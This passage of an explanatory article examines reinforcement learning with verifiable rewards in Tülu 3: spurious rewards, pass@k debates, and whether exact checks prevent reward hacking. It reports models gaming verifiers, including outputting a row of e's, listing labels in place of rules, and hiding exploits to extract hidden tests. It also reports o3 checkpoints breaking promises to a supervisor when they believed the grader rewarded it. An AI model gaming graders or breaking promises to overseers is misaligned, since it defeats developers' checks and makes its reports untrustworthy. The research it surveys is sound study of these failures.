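Random rewards can reinforce what a model already tends to write because of PPO's 20% limit on changes to a token's probability, which GRPO shares. With random rewards, the advantages average zero, so their effects on each token should cancel out. The limit upsets this balance because, above it, a positive advantage no longer raises a token's probability, but a negative one still lowers it. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never stops its probability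 from rising. Over many updates, the training favours whatever the model was already likely to write. In runs without the limit, random rewards no longer gave a consistent gain, although a few runs improved by chance.

The low starting score also inflates the gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4 with its default prompt but 68.8 when the team put meaningless placeholder Latin in front of the question, a gain of 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a related objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, after comparing the papers' starting scores with official and standardized results. They argued that training meant to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than a better prompt does.

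Researchers still disagree about why bad rewards can help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, describes two alternatives to the explanation based on the 20% limit. The first is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues also found that most of the benefit of bad rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The second is that the effect depends on how strong the model is. The argument for this is that the bias from the limit is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

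*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found large gains in models outside the Qwen family, although the effect had at first looked specific to Qwen. In the 2025 experiments, OLMo 2 7B gained substantially only from correct rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse with random ones. In the 2026 experiments, an intermediate version of OLMo 2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems after training with coin-toss rewards, even though the training "questions" were strings of random tokens preceded by an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. A model's family therefore does not determine the effect, which seems to depend on how much ability the starting model has but does not yet use.

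This probably does not account for Tülu 3's own gains. SFT and DPO had already taught the model to answer maths questions in the expected way, which leaves less unused ability for a random reward to bring out. When Shao and colleagues trained the finished Tülu 3 8B further, correct rewards produced a small additional gain on MATH and clearly beat random ones. That experiment used GRPO, different problems and no KL penalty, so it is not a repeat of the original run. A control run with random rewards, starting from the DPO model, would have settled the question, and *Spurious Rewards* now recommends such controls for all RLVR research.

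### New ability, or likelier answers

Even when a gain depends on correct rewards, the model may be solving familiar problems more reliably rather than learning to solve new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

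Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves problem A on 60% of attempts and problem B on 1%, so its average pass@1 is 30.5%. Given 256 attempts at each, it almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises A to 95% and lowers B to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to about 48% while pass@256 falls to 61%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families, including Llama 3.1 8B, and in maths, coding and visual reasoning. RLVR models scored higher at k = 1, but the models they started from overtook them as k grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32B model without RLVR scored about 9 points higher than its RLVR version at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because the researchers read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it could solve and found at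 least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that RLVR makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently, and that the base model limits which problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. RLVR typically samples 8 or 16 answers per problem. If one of eight is right, the model's chance of solving the problem on each attempt is roughly 1/8, so pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs, the last 15 raised pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%,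 while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR, although a larger number stopped being solvable. Some of the newly solvable problems may not reflect new ability, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

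*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides a cleaner case, using a family of programming puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 training puzzles, it solved all 100. A method that only made existing answers more likely would have had almost no correct answers to reinforce. The puzzles are artificial and the staged training went beyond the plain RLVR of Tülu 3, but the result rules out the claim that reinforcement learning can never enable a model to solve problems that it could not solve in practice before training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) takes a middle position, that the same training can shrink the range of solvable problems in one stage and expand it in another.

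The modest reading is more likely for Tülu 3 itself. Its runs were short, the KL penalty kept it close to the DPO model, and it trained on problems it could often solve already. Lambert held a similar view of small-scale RLVR in 2025, when he wrote on Interconnects that much of the open work was partly about formatting, but he expected much larger runs to teach models new behaviour. He guessed, while saying he had no firm evidence, that post-training used 1–3% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 and 10–30% for its successor, o3.

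### How the method spread

Tülu 3 gave the method its name, but DeepSeek-R1 did more to establish it. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning with checkable answers could work directly on a pretrained model, without SFT. Chen and colleagues trace the modern range of RLVR recipes to Tülu 3, DeepSeek-R1 and two other open projects. Ai2 kept its original order of SFT, DPO and RLVR for OLMo 3 in November 2025, but by 2026 RLVR had become one part of longer recipes elsewhere.

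## Whether checkable rewards prevent reward hacking

RLVR is appealing partly because it seems to remove a weakness of RLHF. A reward model can overrate a long or confident answer, but a program that checks answers against a key will reject 26 when the key is 27, however well the answer is written. The argument is good for questions like that, but much weaker for the constrained instructions that Tülu 3 also trained on, and later models have exploited the tests that check their code.

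### Why an exact check should be harder to exploit

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above the mean is then, on average, only 2 points above the mean in true quality. The other 2 points are error, and reinforcement learning rewards them equally. The share of error is likely to grow as the model being trained drifts towards kinds of answers missing from the reward model's training data.

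An exact check of a maths answer gives the model much less to exploit than a learned score does. The verifier still makes mistakes, such as passing the right number after muddled working, but the model gains nothing by exaggerating them, because no answer can earn more than 10 points. A learned score has no fixed maximum, so if it rewards padding, a slightly longer answer scores slightly higher, and training can make answers much longer.

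The argument that checkable rewards prevent reward hacking depends on the correct answer being hard to guess. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses is right about half the time, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses.

### Who made the claim

The Tülu 3 paper reports cases in which RLVR caused over-optimization. Lambert's release-day post, *Tülu 3*, presented reinforcement learning without a reward model as a way to "boost specific skills". In January 2025, Ai2 emphasized how well the recipe worked at 405B.

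Lambert made the explicit claim about reward hacking later, in *Lecture 5* of his online course, which covers models up to April 2026. One reason he gives for why reinforcement learning now works on language models is that maths and code give unambiguous rewards, "avoiding the reward hacking problems of RLHF". He also says that verifiable rewards resist over-optimization, which is why developers usually set β to zero when they train on single-turn maths problems.

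These are lecture slides, so they leave out qualifications that Lambert has made elsewhere. Soon after OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, he wrote in the subtitle of his Interconnects post *OpenAI's o3* that over-optimization was back and "weirder than ever". The lecture's claim also covers only maths and code, not instructions with constraints, where Tülu 3 had the most visible trouble.

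### Ai2's comparisons with a reward model

Two experiments in the Tülu 3 paper support using verifiers. In one, the team added a reward model's score to the verifier's score. The resulting models did worse on GSM8K than models trained on the verifier's score alone, and their average scores across the tests were noisier.

Adding the reward model's score to the verifier's can do harm even if the model being trained exploits nothing. Suppose two correct answers to the same problem each get 10 points from the verifier, and the reward model adds +1 to one and −3 to the other. Training then favours the answer with 11 points over the one with 7, for reasons that may have nothing to do with mathematics. Such noise could slow learning by itself, which is a good reason to leave the reward model out.

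The team also tried online DPO, in which the current model writes new answers, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. This gave little or no gain on GSM8K and lowered the MATH score. The experiment changed both the training algorithm and the reward, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reward. A reward model that is bad at judging mathematics would also produce this result.

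Neither experiment measured how often a model exploits each kind of reward. A controlled comparison would train the same model with the same algorithm on each reward, stop both runs at the same KL divergence, and have independent judges count the bad answers among the highest-scoring ones. Ai2 did show that a verifier was the more useful reward for grade-school and competition maths.

### Over-optimization in Tülu 3's own runs

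The paper also contains evidence against the broader claim. When the team lowered β, the model drifted further from the DPO model, and its average score usually fell as it drifted. This is over-optimization but not necessarily reward hacking, because a model that solves more maths problems and gets worse at other tasks has still earned its reward in the intended way. The 8B model's weaker resistance to jailbreaks may be a loss of this kind.

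The runs on constrained instructions produced clearer cases of hacking. In one example, the model had to measure the length of a pen in centimetres and use the letter e 14 times. With β at 0.01, it output the letter e 14 times, separated by commas, and nothing else. With β at 0.1, it wrote that a typical pen is about 15 centimetres long and added that the letter e appears 14 times, though it actually appears 15 times. A verifier that requires exactly 14 would therefore give 10 points to the useless answer and nothing to the sensible one.

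The verifier would count the letter correctly both times, but the count is a very small part of what a user wants from a reply. A reward can fail because the program makes a mistake in its check, as when the GSM8K verifier rejects a correct answer that ends with a stray number. It can also fail because the program checks the wrong thing, or only part of the right thing. Replacing a reward model with exact code mostly fixes the first kind of failure. The second kind is easy to overlook in maths problems, because the correct number is most of what the user wants.

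Exact rewards that miss the intended goal are much older than language models. Interconnects cites a boat-racing game that OpenAI described in 2016, in which the agent earned points for hitting green targets along the course. The game counted the points correctly, without a learned judge, but the agent learned to circle a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and never finished the race.

### New constraints

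A model can also pass a check for the intended reason and still learn less than the developers hoped. The final 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval but 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, a held-out test with 52 constraints that IFEval does not use. If the model had learned to follow instructions in general, its score should not have dropped 58 points on new constraints.

Other models showed a similar gap, so RLVR is not the only cause. The new constraints may be harder, which would lower every model's score. Many developers had also trained on the kinds of constraints IFEval uses by then, with or without reinforcement learning. The gap is therefore good evidence that IFEval overstates how well models follow instructions, but weak evidence about RLVR.

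Ai2 studied the question in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a test called IFBench. IFBench has 58 types of constraint and IFEval has 25, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), which uses both tests. Ai2 concluded that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and have difficulty generalizing to new ones. Models still found IFBench challenging after training aimed at instruction following.

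The paper also acknowledges that code cannot check many of the constraints real users set, such as a request for a warmer tone, and that the ones it can check sometimes seem contrived. Adding more constraint types cannot remove this limit. Researchers who want to test the constraints that code cannot check go back to a learned judge. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning* used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on a benchmark that includes constraints on style and situation.

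### Later models and exploited verifiers

The problem in the pen example is not limited to artificial writing constraints. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found something similar in logical reasoning. The models had to work out a general rule from examples and state it, but those trained with RLVR systematically stopped looking for rules and listed each example's label instead.

Suppose a model sees six numbered objects, and the hidden rule is that red objects are positive. It could state that rule or list objects 1, 4 and 5 as positive. Both answers sort the six objects correctly, so a verifier that checks only those six passes both. The list can't classify a seventh object, so a verifier that also tested the answer on new objects would reject it.

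Code offers more opportunities for reward hacking, because a program can pass its unit tests without doing what the user asked, and an agent with access to the files may be able to find or change the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as common in the reinforcement learning that companies use to train coding models. It cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests frontier models before release. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The lecture is right that code gives unambiguous rewards in the sense that tests either pass or fail, but a model can pass them by cheating.

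Exploits do not appear in every run. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to make open models learn to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers scored answers with a secure verifier and an insecure one, and measured hacking by the gap between the two rewards. They varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits.

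One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce exploits that the model sometimes tries. If one answer in 10,000 contains an exploit, one will appear about every 45 batches in a run with 224 answers per batch. More capable models should find exploits more often, which would explain why these results differ from METR's. EleutherAI also found that Llama models were markedly worse at finding exploits, even when told to look for them. Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, so a lack of obvious exploits in its maths runs would be weak evidence that a stronger model couldn't exploit its verifiers.

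### Better verifiers, mixed rewards and KL limits

Developers can often fix a known loophole, so defenders of RLVR can argue that these are faults of particular rewards. For example, testing a proposed rule on new objects defeats the list of labels, because the list doesn't include them. Loopholes that nobody has noticed are harder to close, and the GPT-5.6 Sol case shows that hiding the tests gives a model an incentive to search for the tests.

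Another fix is to reward quality as well as meeting the constraint, so that a row of e's no longer earns full reward. Tülu 3 reports that adding reward-model scores hurt performance on maths, but this is weak evidence against the fix because the verifier already covered most of what mattered there. Lambert says that developers now commonly mix verifiers with rubrics and other rewards, and that the clean division between RLHF and RLVR is mainly a teaching device. However, wide use of mixed rewards does not show that they reduce hacking, and adding a learned judge brings back errors that training can exploit.

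*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) offers a way to measure the problem by training a model against one verifier and then evaluating it with a panel of three frontier judges from different model families. The paper's metrics cover both exploitation of the verifier and rubrics that omit something important. An incomplete rubric creates the same problem as in the pen example, since even a perfect judge would reward the wrong answer if the rubric covered only the letter e.

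Tülu 3 relied on a stronger KL penalty as its remedy. This helped in the pen example, where the model at least gave a length when β was 0.1. But when the prompt asked for the same measurement in five paragraphs, the model wrote only "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, at both values of β. The final 8B run used an intermediate value, 0.05. The paper shows only a few chosen examples, so it is unclear how often either model replied this way. The examples suggest that a stronger penalty makes the text more sensible but somewhat reduces compliance with the constraint, and that it does not correct the reward.

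Developers largely dropped the penalty when training on maths, but Lambert says it is now "creeping back" in long agentic tasks. They are using it there to keep training stable, so its return is not evidence that it prevents hacking.

### Models that aim at the grader

Even if the verifier matched the goal perfectly during training, a model could still learn to work out what the verifier rewards and produce that, instead of learning to do the task well. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this tendency reward-seeking. As long as the verifier rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that learned to do the task. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, because a model might learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing the verifier at all.

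To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

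They tested checkpoints from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in how often the model broke its promise under the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the larger change was the drop in that rate once it believed that the grader valued honesty. It could keep the promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would score well. A separate test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

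The researchers also used coding style choices with no correct answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

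Training a model to cheat on tests made it shift further towards the grader's preferred style. In a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that outside researchers had trained this way, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

This is serious evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not that verifiers do this more than reward models. The study had no matching run trained on human preferences, and a model trained that way might learn to seek a judge's approval instead. The o3 checkpoints also came from a much larger training effort than Tülu 3's RLVR stage, and nobody has reported the same test on Tülu 3.

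Reward-seeking also complicates the usual remedy for narrow learning, which is to train on a wider range of tasks. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen reward-seeking because trying to satisfy the grader works in nearly all environments, while a trick that works on one verifier is useless in most others. They also warn that broader training may not remove the tendency, since a skilled reward-seeker can score as well as a model that does what its developers intend. If they are right, training on more types of constraint might narrow the gap between IFEval and IFBench while making the model more attentive to how it is graded.
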